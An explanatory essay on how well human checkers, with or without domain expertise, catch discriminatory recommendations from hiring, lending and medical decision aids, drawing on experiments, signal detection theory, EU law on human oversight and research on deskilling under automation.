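# Domain expertise and the checking of discriminatory algorithmic recommendations

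## Decision aids, discriminatory recommendations and the people who check them

A decision aid is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person makes the final decision. Recruiters use them to sort applications, loan officers to grade borrowers, hospital doctors to read scans, and public agencies to pick out claims that need a closer look. Some recommendations are discriminatory, meaning that they treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, either directly or through a variable that stands in for it. The checker, the employee who sees a recommendation and may accept or override it, is often the last person who can stop a discriminatory one.

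People disagree about how well checkers catch discriminatory recommendations, and how much this depends on their domain expertise (knowledge and practised judgement in the work itself). Some think that people who know the work well will catch them. Others think that the aid lowers the skill involved in checking, or that nobody who looks at one case at a time, however skilled, can see enough to detect discrimination.

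In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) showed pairs of applicants to 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, about two thirds of whom had a decision aid. On a specimen screen that grades each fact about the applicants, applicant A is a German man aged 18 to 34 with a middling education, and applicant B is an Italian woman aged 35 to 54 with a low level of education. Both have a high income and a low interview score. A gets a double plus for being male, a plus for being German and a plus for his age. B gets a double minus for being female, a minus for being Italian and a neutral grade for her age. Their grades for education, income and interview are identical. A's overall grade is a plus and B's is a minus. Below these grades are two boxes, one to hire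 A and one to hire B.

Strike out the grades for gender and nationality and the gap nearly closes. Only age still separates the two, and age is itself a protected characteristic in EU employment law, although the researchers classed it as non-sensitive. A recruiter who ticks the box for A has gone along with discrimination that the screen displays openly. (Professionals in the experiment turned out to be as likely to follow a discriminatory aid as a fair one.)

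### Three ways an aid can discriminate

The model behind the specimen screen uses protected characteristics directly, since gender and nationality are inputs that affect the grade. Advice can be discriminatory without being inaccurate. Gaudeul and colleagues trained two hiring models on data from 528 volunteers, who had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The model that used gender and nationality predicted high scorers with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the model that did not. The researchers had no separate test set, so both figures may overstate the models' accuracy. On these figures, the discriminatory model was the better predictor, so a checker who looked only for inaccurate advice would have had less reason to question it.

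An aid can also discriminate through a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. Postcode is the usual example, since in a segregated city it reveals a good deal about ethnic origin. The "fair" model in the same experiment ignored gender and nationality but kept monthly income, which is correlated with gender where women earn less than men. The researchers had first tried a toolkit of bias-correcting methods, but they could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so they removed both inputs. A recruiter using that version sees gender marked as irrelevant and has to know, or suspect, that it may still affect the recommendation through another variable.

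A decision aid can also make more errors for one group than for another. Suppose a lending aid wrongly refuses 5 in every 100 reliable borrowers from the majority population and 15 in every 100 from a minority, perhaps because its training data contained few minority borrowers. This fits the definition of a discriminatory recommendation less neatly, because the aid need not use any input that stands in for group membership, yet reliable minority borrowers are three times as likely to be refused. The disparity is visible only in counts across many applicants, which is why *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns the monitoring of group fairness to people who watch aggregate data over days or weeks.

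### From noticing to a better decision

Checking has several steps, and a checker can fail at any of them. The recruiter has to notice a possible problem with the recommendation, judge whether it reflects discrimination or a legitimate difference between the applicants, override it, and make a better decision. Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For monitoring to succeed, they argue, the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must detect them and interpret them correctly. Expertise can help with detection and interpretation, but it does little for availability, because even an expert recruiter cannot notice a cue that the screen leaves out.

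Staff can notice a discriminatory recommendation without overriding it, most clearly where managers obstruct overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories that determined their level of support, and client advisors had formal authority to change the category. According to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the advisors had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In offices with such managers, the number of overrides is poor evidence of what the advisors noticed.

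Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set four conditions for an effective overseer. As Faas, Kerstan and colleagues explain them in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise and deal with a risk (epistemic access), control over their own conduct (self-control, which fatigue can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Domain expertise mainly affects epistemic access, so an expert recruiter who is exhausted, indifferent or under orders not to interfere would still fail one of the other conditions.

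Nor does an override guarantee a better decision. In the specimen case the only alternative to A is B, and once the tainted grades are gone the two applicants are nearly level, so it is far from obvious that B is the right choice. A checker may also override for bad reasons. Researchers have names for three patterns that recur in this literature:

- Automation bias is accepting automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing what the aid fails to flag.
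- Algorithm aversion is rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision.
- Selective adherence is following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs and rejecting it when it does not.

A recruiter who prefers men can show selective adherence with both kinds of aid, following the discriminatory one and overriding the fair one.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing checking with signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception for describing how people distinguish signals from noise. It separates a checker's sensitivity, which is how well they tell bad recommendations from sound ones, from their threshold, which is how much doubt they need before overriding a recommendation (Langer and colleagues call this "response bias").

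Suppose a recruiter sees 100 recommendations, of which 20 are discriminatory and 80 are sound. If the recruiter overrides 60% of the discriminatory ones and 10% of the sound ones, they catch 12 discriminatory recommendations, miss 8 and override 8 sound ones.

The standard measure of sensitivity, written d′, combines the two percentages:

d′ = z(share of discriminatory recommendations overridden) − z(share of sound recommendations overridden)

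Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For this recruiter d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. The formula assumes that the recruiter's doubts about sound recommendations and about discriminatory ones follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. Moving the threshold changes how much doubt the recruiter needs before acting, but it doesn't move the curves.

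| Checker | Discriminatory, caught (of 20) | Discriminatory, missed | Sound, overturned (of 80) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Same sensitivity, lower threshold | 16 | 4 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Same sensitivity, higher threshold | 8 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Greater sensitivity, same share of sound ones overturned | 17 | 3 | 8 | 2.3 |

With the lower threshold, the recruiter catches 16 discriminatory recommendations instead of 12, but also overturns 12 more sound ones. The recruiter has become more suspicious without becoming more skilled. A checker who overrides every recommendation catches all 20 discriminatory ones without showing any skill. To establish that people are good at recognising bad advice, an experiment must therefore report how often they reject good advice as well as how often they reject bad advice.

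Which threshold is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, not on the checker's skill. If every mistake counts the same, the high threshold is best, with 15 mistakes compared with 16 at the starting point and 24 at the low threshold. Someone who thinks it much worse to reject a woman for being a woman than to overturn a sound recommendation will prefer the low threshold, despite the larger number of mistakes.

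When advice is inaccurate, the outcome often shows who was right, for example when a borrower repays or defaults. Unfair advice adds a further complication because, as Langer and colleagues point out, somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. The figure of 20 discriminatory recommendations depends on that choice. Under a standard that covers gender and nationality but not age, the same batch might contain 15, and the same recruiter would get a different score for the same decisions.

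### What a checker may know

Four things that a checker may bring to the task are easy to confuse, and studies often run them together.

Domain expertise lets a recruiter ask why income should count towards a hiring grade, or whether a low interview score means much in a job with little talking. Years in the job are easy for researchers to record but are only a rough measure of expertise, since a person can spend ten years in a post without improving. Gaudeul and colleagues asked their participants how long they had worked in human resources or banking, and 44% had more than five years' experience. That figure does not measure how well they could pick a good applicant.

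AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. In the specimen case, this would include knowing that the grades beside each fact come from a separate explanation method, which estimates how much each input influenced the model's answer, and that a model without a gender column can still respond to gender. An excellent recruiter may lack this knowledge, and a software engineer may have it without knowing what makes a good hire. Gaube and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who evaluate outputs using their knowledge of the context, from people with technical expertise, and suggest that overseers may also need new forms of expertise.

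Knowledge of discrimination law is separate from expertise in recruitment and knowledge of AI. EU equality law distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A recruiter who has never heard of indirect discrimination may see nothing wrong with a proxy. The age grade on the specimen screen is a good test of this knowledge, because a person can be an expert in recruitment and well informed about AI and still not think of a plus for youth as discrimination.

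### What the law asks of checkers

Two European Union laws directly affect the people who check algorithmic recommendations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It sets no standard of skill for the human who takes part, but it gives organisations a reason to involve one, since a decision that a person really makes is not solely automated. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which disclaims any legal interpretation, warns that a process becomes effectively automated when the checker accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force,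 amending the AI Act*.

The AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems, who must build them so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable awareness of it. *Better together*, a legal study of oversight and fairness under the Act, reads Article 14 as asking overseers to understand and respond to anomalies in the output, potentially including unfair ones. The article covers protection against discrimination under fundamental rights, but does not explicitly give overseers the task of spotting it. An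 opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc observes that when a system only advises, the overseer will typically be the person who uses it, which in hiring means the recruiter.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The authority requirement addresses the Polish problem, at least on paper. Competence is the requirement most relevant to domain expertise, but Article 26 does not define it. An employer could take it to mean skill in recruiting, familiarity with the software or a grasp of equality law, and could staff the role quite differently in each case.

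Article 4 used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a weaker duty to take measures that support its development. The new text adds that employers need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The stated reasons are that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

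The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for those products where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. Many older systems are exempt as well. For example, a recruitment aid already in use before December 2027 is not subject to the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case the deadline is 2 August 2030. Many checkers in private firms may therefore work for years with aids that neither article covers.

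One other amendment, relevant to unequal error rates, now allows deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. It does not require them to do so.

### Less skill needed, or less skill left

The claim that a decision aid "reduces the skill that checking requires" can mean two things, and each needs its own evidence.

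A decision aid can lower or raise the skill a checker needs. This requirement is the least skill with which a checker can reach a stated rate of detection without exceeding a limit on false alarms. The limit is needed because a checker who overrode every recommendation would catch all the discriminatory ones. If an employer wants 16 of the 20 discriminatory recommendations caught and no more than 8 of the 80 sound ones overturned, the checker needs a d′ of about 2.1, which the recruiter in the example does not have. But d′ depends on the screen as well as the person. A newcomer to recruiting might reach 2.1 if the screen shows a double minus next to the word "female", while a veteran might not if the same discrimination is hidden inside an income variable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation tends to leave people with the harder part of the job.

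The claim can also refer to deskilling, in which people lose a skill through lack of practice. Faas and colleagues describe domain experts moving from doing a task themselves to overseeing an AI system's output. A recruiter who has not assessed an application unaided for three years may no longer do it well, and could fall short of the skill the job requires even if that requirement has not changed.

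In the same office, the skill needed to catch discriminatory recommendations can fall while the checkers' own skill declines. If the requirement falls faster than the skill, checkers catch more of these recommendations despite being less able, and an employer might reasonably be content with that until the aid breaks down or changes. Researchers can test whether less skill is needed by comparing expert and inexpert checkers on the same day, with different aids and without one. To measure any loss of skill, they have to follow the same people over months or years and test them with the aid switched off.

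## The case that domain expertise protects

An experienced recruiter can form an opinion without the software's recommendation, bring in facts that the software lacks, recognise an unreliable record, and disagree in a way that colleagues take seriously. A newcomer mostly cannot do these things, and people who trust domain expertise to stop discriminatory recommendations rely on some mixture of them.

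### What an expert brings

A newcomer who sees a minus beside an applicant's name has little basis for questioning it. An expert can rank the applicants before looking at the grades. A recruiter who did this with the specimen screen would probably have ranked applicants A and B close together, and then wondered why one got a plus and the other a minus. Practice also changes what people notice. Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* cites research in which experienced radiologists picked out subtle cues in X-rays that less experienced ones could not see.

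Experts often have information that the software lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. Software that reads only the image cannot account for the cough. Experts can also share such knowledge with others. In an earlier experiment that Allen and Choudhury describe, novices used a machine-learning tool to look for existing inventions relevant to a patent. Only those who also had guidance from expert patent examiners used the tool's results properly.

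An expert may know where the records are biased. A recruiter may have learned that one department marks part-time staff down in every appraisal, or that a field for "career gaps" mostly picks out mothers. This knowledge can help the recruiter spot discrimination, because a model that learns from biased records reproduces the bias, and someone who sees only the model's output can't tell that it has.

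Expertise gives people the standing to challenge a discriminatory recommendation once they notice it. A senior recruiter can object in professional terms, which a manager will find harder to dismiss than a trainee's unease. But when managers forbid overrides, as some did in the Polish job centres, the ban applies to experts too.

### More experience, up to a point

Allen and Choudhury analysed an experiment with 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The company keeps more than 7,000 sets of step-by-step instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. A new tool used the text of each request for help to suggest the instructions most likely to fit. Workers could choose a set, correct details such as a server address and let the tool carry it out, or they could set the request aside unresolved. Most workers got four requests to resolve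 by hand and near-identical versions to resolve with the tool. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

Overall the tool made almost no difference. Workers resolved 70% of requests with it and 68% without it. But the effect varied greatly with experience, as these changes in the share of requests resolved show, in percentage points:

| Years of IT experience | Change with the tool, all requests | Change with the tool, first appearances only |
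|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 | −29 |
| Over 3, up to 6 | +16 | −1* |
| Over 6, up to 9 | +20 | +21 |
| Over 9 | −5* | +5* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero. The right-hand column leaves out requests that the worker had already met in the other mode.

Allen and Choudhury explain the curve by two opposing forces. As workers gain experience, they get better at assessing the tool's suggestions, but more and more slowly, and they also become more averse to accepting them. Both the newest and the most experienced workers put aside many requests for which the tool had the right answer. The newest tended to do this with harder requests, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to resolve, while difficulty made no difference for the veterans. In interviews, veterans said they understood how the company's systems depended on one another, and that they would have to answer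 for it if an automated fix brought down a key server.

In signal detection terms, the veterans may have had greater sensitivity but a lower threshold for rejecting advice. The lower threshold hurt their performance here because nine in ten suggestions were right. The same readiness to reject advice would help more with an aid that often discriminated.

The experiment is weak evidence about catching bad advice because workers saw so little of it. Of the 612 requests they handled with the tool, about 60 came with a wrong top suggestion. Workers rejected about 22 of these, along with about 87 of the 552 correct suggestions. That gives a low d′ of roughly 0.7 for the whole group, and 60 wrong suggestions are too few to compare levels of experience reliably. The evidence for the two forces is also exploratory. Among requests that workers attempted with the tool, success rose with experience,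 as the theory requires, but this result falls just short of statistical significance when the analysis allows for differences between individuals.

### Testing for knowledge that the software lacks

A doctor may be less accurate than a risk score and still know something that the score leaves out, so comparing their accuracy cannot settle whether the doctor adds anything. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can. Call the recorded data X, the expert's decision Ŷ and the outcome Y. If the expert adds nothing to the records, then

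Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that among people with the same records, the expert's decision gives no further information about the outcome. To check this, the researchers pair people whose records are nearly identical, swap the expert's decisions within each pair at random, and repeat the shuffle many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert was probably drawing on something outside the records.

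Suppose a doctor sees 20 pairs of patients with matching records and admits one patient from each pair, and exactly one patient in each pair needed admission. If the doctor chose correctly in 16 pairs, coin flips would do at least as well only about 0.6% of the time. Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency doctors' decisions about acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that the doctors were using information beyond the nine inputs of a common risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

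Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to college advising at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and five specially trained advisers met them. In a randomised trial, this programme had raised grades and graduation rates. The researchers examined 20 kinds of action that advisers could log, across 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They tested whether each kind predicted grades that term, or return the next term, among students with similar records. Five kinds did, and they made up about two thirds of the logged actions (5,615 of 8,385).

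Two of the five kinds of advice were associated with good outcomes. Students who worked on a degree plan with an adviser were more likely to get high grades, and those who received a recommended timetable were more likely to return. The other three, correcting a timetable, warning about slow progress and asking the student to make an appointment, were associated with lower grades. This advice may not have caused the lower grades, since advisers may give it to students they know are struggling.

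Passing the test is weaker evidence of expertise in advising than in forecasting, because advice can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. An action could pass because it helps everyone equally, or because students who already plan to return tend to ask for a timetable. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational records of this kind cannot establish expertise by themselves. They treat passing as necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

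They therefore also read the advisers' notes. One adviser arranged classes close together for a student who could not walk far. Others worked around missing course credits and placement results that had not yet arrived, gaps that an expert should recognise. But the researchers had no access to the software's risk scores, so they could not tell when an adviser disagreed with a score. They also matched students mainly on facts from the time of enrolment, so an adviser who only looked up last term's grades might pass the test, even though an algorithm could have used those grades too.

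### Useful knowledge, badly combined

A checker who has valuable information the aid lacks still has to combine it with the aid's advice. Agarwal and colleagues studied how 227 professional radiologists do this. The radiologists read chest X-rays in four conditions: the image alone, the image with AI predictions, the image with clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or all three together. The AI used only the image. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five specialists in chest radiology.

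Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to this standard. The AI predictions did not improve the estimates on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. The predictions improved the estimates when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but made them worse when its predictions were uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

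To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists revise their opinions. In simplified form:

log-odds after seeing the AI's prediction = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds before

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI added to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading, so they gave the AI much too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

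Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient has it. The AI puts the probability at 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would move from 50% to about 59%. But if the AI's 30% comes from the same shadow, it gives the radiologist no reason to raise the estimate. In 22.5% of assessments, correctly combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own judgment would have moved the radiologist in the opposite direction from the prediction taken alone.

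Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, the best arrangement would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This supports the claim that experts know something useful, but weakens the case for using them to check the AI. The researchers also cite a later analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from the AI.

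### From accuracy to fairness

All this evidence is about accuracy, and greater accuracy does not necessarily mean less discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues used two hiring models, and the discriminatory one predicted better.

Private information can correct a discriminatory score or add to the discrimination. A recruiter who learns at interview that an applicant's career gap was parental leave can advance an applicant whom the model marked down. Another recruiter, convinced by long experience that mothers of young children don't stay, can use the same fact to reject the applicant.

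The statistical test cannot tell these recruiters apart if both sets of decisions predict the outcome. At Georgia State, the researchers left race and ethnicity out of the matching because the university keeps them out of its warning systems. If an adviser had treated students differently by race, and race had been correlated with grades among students with otherwise similar records, the test could have identified those actions as possible expertise. The advisers' notes give other reasons, such as missed appointments and heavy course loads, but they don't rule out prejudice, because people seldom write it down.

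An expert's judgement may not be independent of the model's. If a hiring model learned from a firm's past decisions, a recruiter who learned the job there may agree with it because both reflect the same habits. Treating that agreement as confirmation would repeat the radiologists' mistake of counting one source twice. The standard in the radiology experiment has a related weakness, because the five specialists who set it also saw the clinical history. If something in the notes misled doctors generally, a radiologist who made the same error as the specialists would have been scored as accurate.

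Field evidence is mixed. Schechtman and colleagues cite child-welfare screeners who narrowed racial gaps, but also judges in Kentucky who overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Allen and Choudhury cite a 2017 study by Li, which found that expert evaluators at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own areas. Choosing evaluators for their expertise would therefore also have brought in their bias.

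A defender of expertise can answer that novices have prejudices too, and less knowledge to correct them with. That is fair, but it leaves the narrower claim that expertise protects people from a discriminatory decision aid when the expert's own judgement is less biased than the aid's output.

### What would count for or against the view

If the view is right, experts should be better than novices at telling discriminatory recommendations from good ones when both see the same screen. A higher override rate alone would not show this, since the IT veterans also rejected good advice. The experts' advantage should be largest when spotting the discrimination requires knowledge of the work, as with a proxy hidden in an appraisal score, and small when the screen shows a double minus next to the word "female". It should shrink when experts have only the model's inputs. Experts' overrides should also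 reduce unjustified differences between groups.

The view that domain expertise protects against discriminatory recommendations would be much weaker if experts followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, or overrode it mainly when it clashed with their own preferences. A finding that years of service make no difference would weaken the view less, because years of service are only a rough measure of expertise.

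## The case that decision support lowers the skill of the checker

Defenders of domain expertise assume that checking a recommendation requires much the same skill as deciding unaided, and that experienced staff keep this skill once they have an aid. Some critics think an aid makes checking easier, so less specialised staff can do it well. Others think people who work with an aid lose the skill that checking requires, or never acquire it.

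### How an aid can make checking easier

A decision aid can supply knowledge that a less specialised checker lacks. A loan officer who has never dealt with farmers may not know that most of a farm's income arrives at harvest, and software that allows for this can keep the officer from misreading a bank statement. An aid also gives the checker something to compare applicants against. A recruiter with a recommendation only has to say whether it looks right, instead of working out alone how much each part of an application should count.

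Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Almost anyone can check a finished sudoku, including people who could never have solved it, because the rules determine whether it is correct. But a recruiter deciding whether to prefer applicant A to applicant B has no such rules to check the answer against.

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, the MIT economist Autor (2024) makes the hopeful case that AI could give people guidance and guardrails as they work, so that many more of them could take high-stakes decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals. He argues that this is attainable but does not forecast it. His model is the American nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who is allowed to diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors could once do. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled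 between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor credits mainly new training programmes and changes in regulation, and partly electronic records that helped these nurses make better decisions.

He also cites experiments in which the least skilled people gained most from AI. In one, professionals with ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time, and the weakest writers using it did about as well as the median writer working without it. In another, new customer-service agents with suggested replies reached the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten. These results concern the quality of finished work with an aid that usually helped, so they don't show that a novice can recognise a bad suggestion. In Allen and Choudhury's experiment, the least experienced IT workers did worse with the tool than without it.

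On Autor's own account, an aid can bring a decision within reach of a well-trained nurse, but it cannot remove the need for training. Without a foundation of training, he writes, AI is "a structural hazard". He imagines an amateur who follows an online video to replace an old fuse box and finds halfway through that the box differs slightly from the one in the video. Someone with basic electrical training could adapt, but the amateur risks a shock or a fire.

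### Which part of the job the aid takes over

Whether a job demands less expertise after software takes over some of its tasks depends on which tasks those are. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, describe two American occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks that had taken some training, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

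| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the contrast by assuming that workers must be able to do every task that remains in their job, and that anyone who can do a difficult task can also do an easier one. If software takes over the expert tasks, less expert people can enter the job, which holds down pay. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

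To test this, the researchers compared official task descriptions for 303 occupations. They treated rare, field-specific words as signs of expertise and used them to estimate how the expertise required in each job had changed. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in jobs that came to require more expertise, while the reverse happened in jobs that came to require less. The pattern fits their explanation but doesn't exclude others. They acknowledge, for instance, that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because more productive clerks had met all the demand for their work.

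The same reasoning applies to recruiters. If an aid ranks all the applicants and the recruiter only books interviews with the top five, the aid has taken over the expert task, and the firm can give the job to an office assistant. But if the aid only removes applicants who lack a required licence, the recruiter spends more of the day on difficult comparisons, and the job demands more expertise.

A decision aid also adds a task, because someone has to check its recommendations. In Autor and Thompson's data, adding tasks that required more expertise than a job's average was associated with higher pay, as was removing easy tasks. Checking for a hidden proxy could well require that much expertise, so an employer who took it seriously might need more skilled recruiters even though the software had made ranking easier.

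Pay and employment data cannot measure how well anyone does this checking. If a firm replaced its recruiters with assistants and nobody counted the discriminatory recommendations the assistants missed, the job would appear to need less expertise, even though catching 16 out of 20 discriminatory recommendations might take as much skill as before.

### Borrowing the standard from the aid

An assistant who has learned from the aid what a good applicant looks like cannot use that knowledge to catch the aid's mistakes. Suppose the aid marks down part-time experience, which in this firm is mostly held by women. If the assistant also comes to regard part-time experience as a weakness after a year of reading the aid's rankings, the assistant is no longer checking them independently.

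The point can be put in the notation of Alur and colleagues' test. Call the recommendation as it appears on the screen R, the assistant's decision to accept or override it V, and the fact of whether it is discriminatory D. If the assistant has no standard except the aid's own, then

V ⊥ D | R

Among recommendations that look alike, the assistant overrides discriminatory ones exactly as often as sound ones, so d′ is zero.

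Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in industrial plants. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. An operator whose judgement was too poor to make the decisions is unlikely to be able to correct them. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task" and thought the operator could at most judge whether a decision seemed broadly acceptable.

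The objection is weaker when a recommendation discriminates openly, because the checker can take the standard from the law. Checking for proxies still requires domain expertise. To judge whether a proxy such as part-time experience should count, the checker has to know whether it matters for the job.

An employer can also supply a second standard through a separate tool. Gaube and colleagues describe a hypothetical hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the answers. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A warning tool shows the hiring manager the error rate and sound quality for each interview, so the manager can notice the problem without knowing anything about speech recognition. But to correct it, the manager has to ignore the score and assess the applicant independently,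 which takes as much skill as recruiting without an aid.

### How skill fades

Bainbridge's wider argument concerns plants and aircraft in which automatic controls do the routine work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong. She thought this arrangement undermined itself for several connected reasons.

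Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator can bring an industrial plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching the plant run, the expert may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also build this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it.

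Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. Watching the system does not keep them prepared. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Managers may ask operators to keep a log so that they stay attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

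The first people to supervise an automated plant could rely on skills they had gained by running it by hand, but their successors would never have had that chance. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, might require the most spending on training. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator.

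Part of this argument applies to recruitment. Recruiters don't need an operator's fine timing, and they usually have more than a few seconds to respond, but they too can get out of practice. It is less certain that unaided work ever taught them to recognise discrimination, because recruiters who reject someone for a bad reason seldom find out, whereas plant operators see the effect of a bad adjustment at once. Recruiters' judgement of applicants helps them notice strange recommendations, and an aid may erode that judgement. It may not take away much skill in recognising discrimination, because recruiters may have had little of it to begin with.

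Researchers now apply Bainbridge's argument to AI. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which using an AI system may weaken the expertise needed to oversee it. They attribute this to less practice, missing feedback, automation bias, and the habit of leaving mental work to the machine. They add that as systems improve, people have less incentive to become experts.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and add that the system itself may also get worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. If overseers approve output without looking closely, developers may end up rewarding confident, easily skimmed output, which would lead to more careless approval. A company that retrained its hiring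 aid on accepted recommendations would run a similar risk, because it would count every discriminatory recommendation a recruiter accepted as a success.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This reply is weaker for hiring and lending aids, many of which produce a ranked list much like a search engine's. The paper also groups lost skill with fatigue and inattention, although they need different remedies. A break can help a tired recruiter but won't restore a forgotten ability to assess applicants. Researchers have measured weaker unaided performance among endoscopists and airline pilots accustomed to automation, but they have not isolated the cause.

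### Why a better tool can leave less skill

Bainbridge explains how skill fades but not why a sensible employer would let it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, offer a mathematical model in which letting it fade is the cheapest policy. In the model, staff look for errors with an automated checking tool that sometimes stops working. The tool checks work produced elsewhere, so the nearest equivalent in hiring is bias-warning software that runs beside the decision aid, not the aid itself.

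In the units of their numerical illustration, the evidence available to staff adds up as follows:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + precision of the tool

The 0.25 is what people without special training could detect. Precision measures how informative the tool is, and it falls to zero when the tool stops working. Staff raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases throughout.

Extra human skill improves detection less when the tool is better. Under this formula, raising skill from 1 to 2 increases the share of errors detected from 30% to 44% without a tool, from 59% to 68% with the weakest tool in the illustration (precision 2.25), and from 99.4% to 99.6% with the strongest (precision 16).

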